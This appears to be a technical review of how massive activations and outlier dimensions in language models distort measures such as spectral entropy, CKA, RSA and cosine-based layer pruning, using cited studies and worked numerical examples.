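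A simpler way to separate these explanations is to run the model normally, then recompute the entropy without the first token's row in the table, which changes only the measure. If the valley disappears, that row produced it, whereas a remaining valley would mean that the ordinary tokens really do use fewer directions in the middle layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues don't report this test, and no published study appears to have plotted a language model's whole entropy curve with and without the first token's row.

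Delisle and Tan's variance measurements, described earlier, amount to a partial version of this test, at a single layer. Leaving out the first token nearly eliminated the dominant direction in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B but not in Qwen2.5-7B, where one would have to leave out every massive token.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, provide something close to a depth profile. They collected the vectors of nouns, verbs and adjectives from thousands of English sentences and counted how many principal components it takes to explain a given share of the variance:

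| Model | 50% of variance: first, middle, last layer | 90% of variance: first, middle, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 184, 1, 9 | 835, 1, 452 |
| GPT-2 XL | 113, 1, 118 | 838, 1, 914 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 391, 1, 96 | 1,952, 1, 1,925 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 216, 8, 11 | 1,129, 794, 611 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 404, 310, 41 | 1,772, 2,279, 1,550 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 373, 240, 35 | 1,722, 2,051, 1,119 |

The first three models have an extreme valley, but Llama has none. At the 90% level, Llama's middle layer needs more components than its first. Yet Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a deep valley in Llama 3 8B.

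The choice of rows probably explains the contradiction. Li and Subramani found activations of up to about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama. Llama's first token has massive activations far above that range, so it must be missing from their data. Llama's tokenizer puts a special beginning-of-sequence token before every text, so a noun or verb is never in first position. The tokenizers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 normally add no such token, so a word that opens a sentence is in first position and has the massive activation.

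A few such words can dominate the variance. If one row in 100 has a value of 8,000 in some direction and the ordinary rows have a length of 100, that direction holds about 98% of the variance. In Llama, the comparison comes close to leaving out the first row, and the valley disappears. The comparison is still imperfect, because it pools words from many sentences instead of measuring the tokens of one text.

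Linear classifiers also still identified grammatical features, such as tense and number, in the layers where one component explained 90% of the variance. Their accuracy on English stayed near 0.9 or above throughout the networks. One direction could hardly support that accuracy, so the useful distinctions must lie in the remaining 10% of the variance.

Models trained without extreme activations would offer another test, since they have learned to work without them. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), the largest activation was 378 in a version of Pythia-410M with gated attention, compared with 17,536 in the standard version. Several of the modified models that Sun and colleagues trained would also qualify, and they predicted text as well as the standard one. If the entropy curves of such models have no valley, then good prediction doesn't require one.

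### A correction from protein models

One published correction does include a comparison of results with and without the extreme tokens. In *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models*, Beshkov and Malthe-Sørenssen (2025) studied models that read amino acid sequences. They treated each protein as a curve through the vectors of its amino acids and used the participation ratio to estimate how many directions the curves of 1,377 proteins differ in.

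Their first version included the beginning-of-sequence token in one family of models and the end-of-sequence token in another. These tokens have much longer vectors than the amino acids, so every curve contained one very large jump. An erratum reports that leaving them out raised the effective dimension. The pattern across layers stayed the same, with an expansion in the early layers and a contraction later.

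So the boundary tokens had distorted the level but not the overall pattern. This is reassuring for that study, but it doesn't suggest that the compression valley would survive the same correction. The protein pattern rises and then falls, roughly the reverse of a valley. Each data point is also a whole protein, so the long token affected every point similarly instead of being one extreme row among ordinary ones.

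### Do the newer bottlenecks and cliffs control for this?

Several 2026 papers still treat low entropy as a property of the whole text. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) reports that normalized entropy falls almost to zero in the middle layers of a standard model and concludes that the token representations have collapsed. A design with narrower middle layers avoided the drop. But one massive row also produces an entropy near zero, so the narrower design may have changed the length of the first token's vector and not the variety of the others.

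*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same dip but questions the interpretation. Near the point of lowest entropy, the vectors reflected shared wording most strongly and did poorly on tests of meaning. They separated cleanly by meaning only in later layers, after entropy had begun to rise. These results are hard to reconcile with a bottleneck that discards wording and keeps meaning.

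The most extensive recent case for a bottleneck comes from Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*. Eliasof ran 12 multiple-choice benchmarks through 14 models, centered each prompt's hidden states across tokens and computed their effective rank at five depths. In 99.97% of nearly 20,000 cases, the lowest value was at neither the first nor the last depth. That criterion is lenient, since a minimum placed at random among five depths would meet it 60% of the time. Eliasof repeated the analysis with other ways of preparing the vectors:

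| Preparation | Lowest rank at an intermediate depth | Average rise from the minimum to the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Centered across tokens | 99.97% | 23.2 |
| Centered, then each token scaled to length 1 | 91.3% | 15.9 |
| Neither | 85.7% | 7.6 |

Scaling each token vector to length 1 stops the first token from counting more than any other, but only if it is done before centering. Suppose a prompt has 199 ordinary tokens of length 1 and a first token of length 1,000, all perpendicular to one another. The average vector has a component of about 5 along the first token's direction, so centering gives every ordinary token a value of about −5 there. After scaling, the ordinary tokens have cosines of about 0.96 with one another, and the effective rank is about 1.4, compared with about 199 if scaling comes first.

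When the first token's vector has length 100, the same procedure gives an effective rank of about 111, so the control works better in models with smaller massive activations. All three preparations include the first token.

Two other results suggest the first token plays a large part in the apparent compression. In Qwen2.5-7B, Eliasof locates the bottleneck at a relative depth of about 0.11, the output of the fourth of 28 layers. Sun and colleagues found that the feed-forward blocks of the fourth and fifth layers create this model's massive activations. The match is approximate because Eliasof measured only nine depths in this analysis.

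The bottleneck also stayed at the same layer when Eliasof reworded the instructions, reordered the answers or replaced them with irrelevant text. Eliasof takes this as evidence of a robust processing stage, but a massive activation that is nearly the same in every text would produce the same stability. In the late layers, however, replacing the answers with placeholders reduced the covariance between the parts of the prompt that had held the answers, so the late reorganization is better supported than the compression before it.

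The bottleneck didn't stand out in an intervention either. Eliasof kept only the strongest patterns of variation across tokens at various layers and measured how much this disturbed the relations between answer options at the end. Intervening within one layer of the bottleneck caused the greatest disturbance in only one of 12 settings.

*Isotropy Cliffs* (Coskun, Rottach and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by building its table from only the last token of many different prompts, which excludes the first token. In five models answering multiple-choice questions, IsoScore rose from about 0.004 in the early layers to about 0.012 and then dropped abruptly. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, these scores correspond to participation ratios of about 17 and 50. The last tokens' representations therefore spread across more dimensions during the first half of the network, where the entropy of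 a single text is already low.

The drop seems to be a real change in processing. It came between half and three quarters of the way through the network, and the answer became much easier to read from the hidden state at the same point. On one benchmark, the accuracy of predictions taken directly from the hidden state rose from 0.26–0.58 to 0.68–0.96 in a single layer. The study's main analysis doesn't correct for outlier dimensions, but these wouldn't easily explain the jump in accuracy.

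The drop also occurs because the last-token representations form four groups when a model selects A, B, C or D. The averages of four groups can differ in at most three directions, so variance concentrates in those directions. This is a kind of compression, but it concerns only the answer at one position.

Coskun and colleagues then removed the ten strongest principal components just after the drop in isotropy, which lowered accuracy by up to 40%. Doing the same in the layers before the drop had little effect. They conclude that the drop is causally important. The more direct explanation is that these components already contained the answer, so removing them deleted it.

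### Why intrinsic dimension follows a different curve

Estimates of intrinsic dimension use distances between neighbouring points instead of variance. A common estimator compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a high-dimensional cloud, these two distances tend to be almost equal. One very distant point hardly affects this estimate, because it isn't any other point's nearest neighbour.

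That may be why entropy dips in the intermediate layers while intrinsic dimension, in earlier work cited by Coskun and colleagues, rises there before it falls. The studies use different tokens as well as different measures, so they don't settle what the ordinary tokens of one text do. But they show that whether the layers appear to compress depends heavily on the statistic.

Neighbour-based estimates are vulnerable to unusually short rows instead. Quemy (2026, *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*) found such rows in the embedding tables of many models. Two ordinary rows of length $\rho$ in unrelated directions are about $\rho\sqrt{2}$ apart, but each is only about $\rho$ from any row near the origin. An ordinary row's two nearest neighbours are therefore both short rows at almost equal distances, so the estimator returns a high dimension.

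In the Pythia models, the estimate rose from 27 at 160 million parameters to 122 at 12 billion. After Quemy removed the shortest tenth of the rows, the estimate was about 10 to 17 at every size. Scaling all rows to the same length gave similar values. These results are for embedding tables rather than layers, but here too, a few unusual rows created a trend that seemed to describe the whole table.

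### Do models mix, compress and refine?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues build a general theory on the valley, which they call Mix-Compress-Refine. It divides the network into three stages according to the length of the first token:

| Stage | Approximate depth | First token's length | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix | 0–20% | Similar to the others | Tokens gather information from one another |
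| Compress | 20–85% | Far greater than the others | Mixing stops and the model condenses what it has gathered |
| Refine | 85–100% | Similar to the others again | The model works out the prediction for each token |

Attention patterns support the boundary between mixing and compression. The researchers measured how evenly each token divides its attention and found that this score fell from 0.7–0.75 to 0.3–0.4 after the first few layers. The score doesn't use the hidden-state table, so it is evidence of a real change in how tokens exchange information. But attention sinks account for much of the fall, so the score isn't independent of the massive activation. The mixing stage also ranges from a single layer in some models to about a fifth of the network in others.

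The claim that the middle layers compress what they have gathered is based almost entirely on the first token's length. The main additional evidence is that classifiers trained on each layer's hidden states did best between 25% and 75% of the way through the network. On 32 tasks that use text vectors, the middle layers did 10 to 20% better than the early and late ones. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that such tasks become easier when the relevant features are concentrated in a few directions.

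Delisle and Tan's classifiers did just as well without the dominant direction, which counts against that explanation. Whatever makes these layers useful lies outside the direction that makes them look compressed. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's vector is very long in almost every layer, so its length can't explain why performance peaks in the middle either.

At the boundary between compression and refinement, the first token's vector goes from more than 1,000 times as long as the others to less than ten times as long, mostly because the others grow. More attention heads also attend mainly to the current token or the one before it. Bloom 1.7B instead returns to broad mixing, which the researchers attribute to its different position encoding.

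They tracked the models' predictions by applying the final normalization and the unembedding matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers. Perplexity fell from above 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end, and in several models it improved fastest in the last stage. This supports the idea that there is a distinct period in which the models refine their next-token predictions.

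Tests with multiple-choice questions put the boundary in a different place. Accuracy stayed nearly flat until 40 to 60% of the way through the network, then rose sharply at a depth well inside the supposed compression stage. Training a separate conversion for each layer gave similar results in three models. The drops Coskun and colleagues found are in much the same region. In Eliasof's test, Qwen2.5-7B answered best from a layer 74% of the way through.

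Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues noticed this earlier change and suggest that the feed-forward blocks need time to process the compressed signal. They don't count it as a separate stage because no massive activation appears or disappears there. The three stages therefore follow the length of the first token's vector, even where the model's behavior changes at a different depth.

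## How do outlier dimensions distort comparisons between layers and models?

Researchers also compare two tables of the same tokens, from different layers or models, to find out which layers do similar work and whether separately trained models learn similar representations. They can't match coordinates directly when the models differ in width or use their coordinates differently, so the usual measures compare how each table arranges the tokens relative to one another.

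### How linear CKA weights directions

The most common of these measures is linear centered kernel alignment, or linear CKA. For two tables $X$ and $Y$ with the same $n$ tokens, after subtracting each column's mean, it is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 1 when the tables arrange the tokens identically, apart from a rotation and a change of overall scale, and 0 when the arrangements are unrelated. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) credits it with reliably matching the corresponding layers of networks trained from different random weights, which several other measures do not.

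As *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity* (2025) notes, CKA has an equivalent form in the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the Gram matrices. Let $\lambda_i$ be the squared singular values of the centered table $X$, and let $u_i$ be the pattern of values that its $i$-th principal direction takes across the tokens, scaled to length 1. With $\mu_j$ and $v_j$ for $Y$,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

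Each $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance along its direction. If the two tables match direction by direction, direction $i$ adds $\lambda_i^2$ to the numerator. A direction with ten times the variance therefore adds 100 times as much, and one whose values are ten times as large adds 10,000 times as much.

Suppose that one direction has 100 times the variance of each of 1,000 others, which gives it 9% of the total. With enough tokens, CKA comes out as follows:

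| The large direction | The other 1,000 directions | CKA | CKA without the large direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large in both tables, with the same pattern | Unrelated | 0.91 | 0 |
| Large in one table, ordinary in the other | Identical | 0.33 | 1 |

An outlier dimension can therefore make unrelated tables look alike or similar tables look different. Changes in low-variance directions, by contrast, can go undetected. *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* (2021) found that CKA did not detect changes outside a representation's top ten principal components.

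### Why centering doesn't help

Subtracting each column's mean sets a constant column to zero, but it leaves variation within a column unchanged and barely changes a single extreme cell.

Suppose the first token has a squared length of 10,000 in two different models. The other 999 tokens have length 1 and spread evenly over 100 directions, so each direction has a $\lambda$ of about 10. CKA is then at least $10^8/(10^8+10^4)$, or 0.9999, even if the two models arrange the ordinary tokens in unrelated ways. The extreme values only have to occur at the same token, not in the same dimension, because CKA compares patterns across tokens.

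Davari et al. (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, found that CKA is sensitive to moving a subset of the points, according to the summary in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). Moving a fraction $p$ of the points by a distance $t$ can add $p(1-p)t^2$ to the variance in that direction, so a large enough shift will dominate CKA however few points move. A massive activation amounts to such a shift applied to one token. Davari et al. conclude that one can often change CKA easily without substantially changing what a model does.

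Maps of CKA between all pairs of layers often contain large blocks of layers that look alike. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) describes follow-up work that traced these blocks mainly to a few dominant data points.

The number of tokens matters too. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* points out that CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random data as the dimensions outnumber the samples. For unrelated tables, each $(u_i\cdot v_j)^2$ averages $1/(n-1)$, so the expected CKA is

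$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1},$$

where PR is the participation ratio. With 500 tokens, this baseline is 0.004 if both participation ratios are 2, and 0.20 if they are 100. Removing an outlier raises the participation ratio and so raises the baseline. A corrected CKA therefore needs more tokens than an uncorrected one, or the debiased version that the same paper describes.

### Distances and neighbors

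Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by computing the distance between every pair of inputs in each system and correlating the two lists of distances. A common distance is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two vectors, which equals cosine distance after subtracting each vector's average over its dimensions. That average changes little when one dimension out of hundreds is large, so a rogue dimension affects this distance much as it affects cosine distance.

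Euclidean distance cancels an offset shared by all vectors, but a dimension whose values vary still affects it. If the values are normally distributed, a dimension with ten times the variance of another adds ten times as much to the average squared distance and a hundred times as much to the variance of the squared distances. That variance drives the correlation between the two lists of distances that RSA compares. Euclidean RSA can therefore weight directions in much the same way as CKA.

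A single extreme token affects only the pairs that include it, or $2/n$ of all pairs among $n$ tokens. With 1,000 tokens, that is 0.2% of the distances. These few distances can still determine the Pearson correlation between the two lists of distances, but in a rank correlation they only occupy the top 0.2% of the ranks. RSA with rank correlation is therefore fairly robust to one massive activation, but not to a rogue dimension.

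Another option is to check whether tokens keep the same neighbors. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, take each token's $k$ nearest neighbors in the two tables, $\mathcal{N}_k^X(i)$ and $\mathcal{N}_k^Y(i)$, and average the overlap:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^X(i)\cap\mathcal{N}_k^Y(i)|}{k}.$$

They use cosine similarity with $k$ = 10 and 10,000 tokens, so chance overlap is about 0.001. One extreme token hardly affects the measure, as with neighbor-based estimates of intrinsic dimension. The measure is invariant only to rotations and uniform rescaling, although they describe it as invariant to global linear transformations. Stretching one axis can change the neighbors. In the earlier example, adding a large dimension that varied between words changed the nearest neighbor of "cat" from "dog" to "tax".

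### Are the middle layers redundant?

Methods for shortening a model often rely on a simpler comparison, the cosine between the hidden state before and after a layer. ShortGPT, a widely used baseline, ranks layers by a score called Block Influence, which Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, write as

$$\mathrm{BI}(\ell) = 1-\cos(H_{\ell-1},H_\ell),$$

where $H_\ell$ is the output of layer $\ell$. ShortGPT removes the layers with the lowest scores. The formula uses the hidden states as they are, without centering them or correcting for large dimensions.

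A large value that the layer doesn't change raises this cosine, just as a shared offset raises the cosine between two tokens. Suppose a token has the value $m$ in one dimension and the rest of its vector has length $r$. If the layer keeps $m$ but replaces the rest with a perpendicular vector of the same length, the cosine is $m^2/(m^2+r^2)$. When $m$ is ten times $r$, the cosine is 0.99, even though the layer has replaced everything in the other dimensions.

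A rogue dimension has this effect at every token, but the effect of a massive activation depends on how one averages. If one averages the cosines of 128 tokens, the first token is only one of 128 terms. Usama and Jung instead average the vectors of each text before taking the cosine. With the LLaMA2-7B figures used earlier, a value of 2,600 then still contributes about 20 to the average of 128 tokens, while each token's ordinary dimensions have a length of about 12.8. Even if a layer replaced everything in the ordinary dimensions, the cosine would still be 0.72 if the tokens' ordinary parts were identical, and 0.997 if they were perpendicular to one another. A layer that creates the massive activation, however, gets a high score whatever else it does.

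Usama and Jung halved the depth of 13 models by grouping similar layers and keeping one from each group. In four models (SmolLM3-3B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B), cosine similarity produced degenerate groupings, with 46% to 58% of all layers in a single group. In the other nine, the largest group under cosine similarity had at most 22% of the layers. Grouping by CKA never put more than 29% in one group.

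A large value carried through many layers would produce this pattern. It keeps the cosine between those layers near 1, whereas CKA's centering removes most of the value if the first token's vector is nearly the same in every text. But massive activations can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B also have them and their layers were grouped normally. Regrouping the layers without the largest dimensions would test the explanation directly.

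Uncorrected cosine also worked well in most models. Compared with grouping by CKA, grouping by cosine left the shortened model's perplexity 9.3 lower on average in nine cases and 25.3 higher in the four degenerate ones.

The paper's headline finding about CKA is weaker than it looks because it compares raw counts of layer pairs. It reports 3.6 to 15.9 times as many highly similar pairs (CKA of at least 0.8) among non-adjacent layers as among adjacent ones. But a model with 36 layers has 595 non-adjacent pairs and 35 adjacent pairs, so the ratio would be 17 if every pair qualified. In Gemma-2-2B all 325 pairs qualified, including the first layer paired with the last, so the threshold can't identify redundant layers in that model.

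Layers in the same group can behave differently. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the groups consisted of layers 0 to 2 and 25 to 27. When Usama and Jung read next-token predictions directly from these layers' hidden states, accuracy ranged from 2% to 78%. Massive activations may explain part of the grouping, since they arise just after layer 2 in this model and shrink again near the last layer in most models.

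Skipping one of layers 7 to 17 raised perplexity by about 4 on average, compared with 312 for a layer in the outer group, so the middle layers are much less critical. But the full model's perplexity is only 6.67, so skipping even one middle layer makes the model substantially worse.

### Layer maps without the largest dimensions

In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to imitate the hidden states of Qwen3-4B. To decide which layers to pair, they computed linear CKA between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, on tokens from 200 texts. They then repeated this without the outlier dimensions, which they took to be the 1% with the largest average magnitude (20 in the small model and 25 in the large one). In the five models they surveyed, the largest dimension was 32 to 83 times the median.

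With all dimensions included, CKA averaged 0.98 in the middle of the map and varied little between pairs. Layers 1 to 15 of the small model all matched layer 6 of the large model best. Counting from 0, layer 6 is the seventh layer, which appears to be where Shi and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's massive activations arise.

Without the largest dimensions, the best matches moved closer to pairs of equal relative depth. But layers 16 to 26 of the large model were never the best match for any layer, and the two models' last layers had a CKA of only 0.38. Yang and colleagues don't report the average CKA without these dimensions, so we can't tell how far it fell from 0.98. They also mapped the small model's vectors into the large model's space with a fixed linear projection. Leaving out the largest dimensions lowered the cosine similarity between paired layers from 0.88 to 0.29.

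This is good evidence that a few dimensions inflated the similarity between the two models. Those dimensions may still be useful for training. When Yang and colleagues left them out of the training target, the small model's final score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 11.3% to 5.6%.

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) also correct for high-variance dimensions when they use CKA to compare GPT-2's hidden states for clean and corrupted versions of a text. Citing Davari and colleagues, they find the five dimensions with the highest variance in the clean version and remove them from both sets of hidden states. Similarity was lowest for random character changes and typing errors, and stayed comparatively high when they shuffled tokens. Typing errors also change how the text splits into tokens, so the two sets no longer line up token by token,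 which by itself lowers CKA.

Their CKA maps show only corrected values, so readers can't tell how much the correction mattered. Each text has 128 tokens, so if they computed CKA on one text at a time, a participation ratio of 40 would give even unrelated tables a CKA of about 0.31.

*Beyond Output Matching* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses CKA without this correction to compare 4-bit versions of the model Nemotron 3 Nano with the original. Its formula subtracts the mean but keeps the dominant dimensions.

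| Version | Average CKA with the original | Last-layer CKA | Accuracy on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized only | 0.993 | 0.983 | 85.0% |
| Then trained to match the original's predictions | 0.958 | 0.740 | 87.9% |
| Trained to match both predictions and CKA | 0.994 | 0.985 | 88.3% |

The version without further training has nearly the highest CKA and the lowest accuracy on this set of competition mathematics problems. This may be because quantization preserved a few large directions and damaged finer distinctions that barely affect CKA. Recomputing CKA without the large directions would test this. Tu and colleagues exclude the inputs to normalization from the comparison, partly because of outliers, and use block outputs instead. But in models that normalize at the start of each block, one block's output is the input to the next block's normalization, so it contains the same outliers.

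### Is similarity between models inflated too?

Outliers can give two models a high CKA even if the outliers are in different coordinates. The two releases of BERT-base that Kovaleva and colleagues studied have different outlier coordinates, but CKA would match these coordinates if their values rose and fell at the same tokens. Many language models have massive activations at the first token, so a comparison of two such models that includes this token gives heavy weight to a pattern they share.

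Measures that compare vectors coordinate by coordinate, such as cosine, do require the same coordinates. Yang and colleagues found that two models from the same lineage, JustRL-1.5B and R1-Distill-1.5B, share 14 of their 15 largest dimensions (93%). Two random sets of 15 among 1,536 dimensions would share 0.15 on average. Cosine between such models could be high even for unrelated texts, so it may reflect their common origin more than how they handle a particular text. We can't tell from this pair how much of their CKA comes from outliers, because models with a common origin are probably similar in other ways too.

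In the Qwen3 pair, the middle layers of the small and large models had a CKA of 0.99 before training, yet the models scored 24.5% and 82.9% on MATH-500. Removing the large dimensions still doesn't make CKA a measure of ability. After training by two other methods, the small model scored 53.4% and 59.0%, but the version that scored 59.0% had a slightly lower corrected CKA with the large model in the last layer (0.546 against 0.570).

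Models trained from scratch can also get a high similarity score when their representations vary mainly along a few directions. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* compares 25 small GPT-2 models trained on English stories, three kinds of program code, or machine code written as text. When reading English sentences, machine-code models that started from different random weights had an average CKA of 0.86, almost as high as the 0.90 for models trained on English. But the machine-code models' participation ratio was only about 3, compared with up to 26 for the English models, so their agreement covers very few directions. The agreement is still well above chance, since the baseline for a participation ratio of 3 with 243 sentences is about 0.01.

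Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that the choice of measure matters little when networks have only as many units as a sufficiently hard task requires. They prove that if two such networks match in neighboring layers up to a linear map and a shift, their individual units must match as well. But two representations can satisfy the theorem's condition and still have a low CKA, as in the second row of the first table above, because a linear map can stretch or shrink any direction. Language models also don't need their outlier dimensions to be large to predict well, so the task doesn't fix the variances that CKA depends on.

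### Conclusions that survive correction

Some findings hold with and without a correction. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared Pythia-1.4B with Mamba-1.4B, which carries information forward in a recurrent state instead of using attention. One direction dominates the variance in Pythia but not in Mamba, and this mismatch can lower CKA. To correct for this, they whitened both models' vectors, using covariances from 10,000 tokens of general text.

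After whitening, the two models were much more alike on sentences about one kind of fact, such as people's occupations, than on general text. The difference doesn't depend on whitening, since the average CKA without it was 0.78 for the facts and 0.52 for general text. Sample size may explain part of the difference, because the sets of facts are probably much smaller than 10,000 tokens. It probably affects the unwhitened figures less, because whitening raises the participation ratio and therefore the CKA expected by chance.

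*Language, Not Code Abstraction* offers a more detailed test. It uses RSA to compare the same GPT-2 models with brain recordings of people reading the 243 sentences. It then centers the models' vectors and removes up to three leading principal components. These are the highest rank correlations over the layers:

| Training | Original vectors | Centered | Without top component | Without top two | Without top three |
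|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English stories | 0.139 | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0.057 | 0.042 |
| Best of the four code types | 0.070 | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| None (random weights) | 0.072 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.026 |

The English models stay ahead at every step of the correction, so their lead doesn't come only from a few dominant directions. But the lead shrinks from 0.067 to 0.012, and centering alone accounts for more than half of that drop.

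## What is agreement between measures worth when they share a confounder?

Papers often back a claim about a model's layers with several measures that agree. This agreement is strong evidence only if the measures would rarely be wrong together. Spectral entropy, CKA and cosine similarity can all be wrong together because one large dimension can dominate each of them.

Suppose that a hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%. Two tests each come out positive 90% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. One positive result raises the probability to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. How much a second one adds depends on whether the tests fail together:

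| Relation between the tests | Both positive if true | Both positive if false | Probability after two positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81% | 4% | 95% |
| Always give the same result | 90% | 20% | 82% |

Agreement between two tests can even count against a hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each test is positive 60% of the time, independently. If it is false, an outlier makes both tests positive 40% of the time, and otherwise both are negative. One positive result then raises the hypothesis's probability to 60%, but two positive results lower it to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.40), or 47%.

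In philosophy of science, the variety-of-evidence thesis, as Claveau and Grenier state it, holds that more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon distinguish between lines of evidence that rest on different materials, assumptions or theories and lines that are probabilistically independent. They argue that the first kind of independence isn't enough to justify an argument from agreement. Measures of hidden states often have only this first kind, since their formulas differ but the same outlier can affect them all.

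### One dimension, three measures

Suppose two layers each have 768 independent dimensions with mean 0 and variance 1, and that these dimensions are unrelated between the layers. Both layers also contain one further dimension, which depends on a token's position and has the same values in each. Its mean is 20 and its variance is 100. With many tokens, the CKA between the layers, the participation ratio of each layer and the mean cosine within each layer are

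$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100^2}{768+100^2} \approx 0.93, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{(768+100)^2}{768+100^2} \approx 70, \qquad A_{\cos} \approx \frac{20^2}{768+20^2+100} \approx 0.32.$$

The last formula divides the average product by the average squared length. If the shared dimension is normally distributed, averaging the cosines themselves gives 0.29.

| Correction | CKA | Participation ratio | Mean cosine |
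|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 70 | 0.32 |
| Mean subtraction | 0.93 | 70 | 0 |
| Standardization | 0.001 | 769 | 0 |

Without standardization, a researcher might conclude that the layers do nearly the same work, use few directions and place their tokens in a cone. All three conclusions would come from one dimension with 11.5% of the variance. The numbers are correct because the layers do share that dimension, but it would be a mistake to extend them to the other 768 dimensions.

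If one dimension has a share $p$ of the variance, the participation ratio is at most $1/p^2$, however the rest of the variance is distributed. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the largest dimension's share ranged from about 1% to 17% across their eight models. At 17% the limit is about 35, so even a moderate share can affect this measure.

The three measures respond to different properties of the dimension. If its mean were 0, the mean cosine would be 0, while CKA and the participation ratio would stay the same. If its value were exactly 20 for every token, the mean cosine would be 0.34, but CKA would be 0 and the participation ratio 768. All three agree only because the planted dimension has both a large mean and a large variance.

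Chance also links CKA to the participation ratio, as described earlier, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ties CKA's baseline to effective dimension. With 10,000 tokens, the standardized CKA in the planted example would be about 0.07 instead of 0.001, and almost all of that 0.07 would be due to chance.

### Four summaries of the same matrices

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, asked how many distinct states the residual stream passes through. They averaged the token vectors of each of 10,000 web passages, in every layer of sixteen models, and computed the CKA between all pairs of layers. If $C_{ij}$ is the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$, their definition of effective depth for a model with $L$ layers simplifies to

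$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}.$$

The effective depth is 1 divided by the average entry of the CKA matrix, so it is $L$ when the layers are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. It can be low even when no layer is idle, because the residual stream is a running sum. If every layer added an unrelated update of the same size, an earlier layer $i$ and a later layer $j$ would have a CKA of $i/j$, and the effective depth would be $2L/(L+1)$, which is always below 2. Fifteen of the sixteen models fell 21% to 44% below this reference value.

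As a check, Gahtan and colleagues summarized the same CKA matrices in three other ways for thirteen of the models: the participation ratio of each matrix's eigenvalues, their effective rank, and the number of adjacent layer pairs with a CKA below 0.95. Effective depth, participation ratio and effective rank gave almost identical rankings of the models, with correlations above 0.98. The count was noisier but showed the same overall pattern.

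The paper calls these methods independent, but they all have the same input. Their agreement shows that the ranking of models doesn't depend much on the formula. It can't show that the matrices are free of a confounder, because the summaries would agree just as well on inflated values. To see this, suppose that a model has 32 unrelated layers that all share the planted dimension, so that every pair has a CKA of 0.93:

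| Summary | Uncorrected | Standardized |
|---|---|---|
| Effective depth | 1.07 | 30.8 |
| Participation ratio | 1.15 | 32.0 |
| Effective rank | 1.63 | 32.0 |
| Count with a threshold of 0.95 | 32 | 32 |

Three of the summaries wrongly indicate that the layers barely differ. The count avoids this error only because the CKA of 0.93 is below its threshold. If the dimension's variance were 150 instead of 100, CKA would be 0.97 and the count would be 1.

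Gahtan and colleagues did vary the matrices in a separate set of tests, which are much stronger evidence. They used only the second token of each passage, scaled every token's vector to length 1 before averaging, or removed the top principal components from each layer. These are the distances below the reference value, with negative numbers for models above it:

| Model | First token's greatest relative length | Original method | Second token only | Tokens scaled | Top component removed |
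|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 11 | −17% | 42% | 34% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310 | 24% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 203 | 21% | 33% | 42% | 35% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5 | 41% | 35% | 41% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.5 | 31% | 16% | 44% | 38% |
| Pythia-70M | 10 | 28% | −7% | 30% | 20% |

After the correction, Gemma went from being the only model above the reference to being well below it. Comparing four summaries of the uncorrected matrix could not have revealed this. In Llama and Mistral, the layers looked less alike before the correction than after it. This is probably because the first token's vector is very long in some layers but not in others, which lowers the CKA between them. Even if that vector is the same in every passage, its weight in the average varies with the passage's length.

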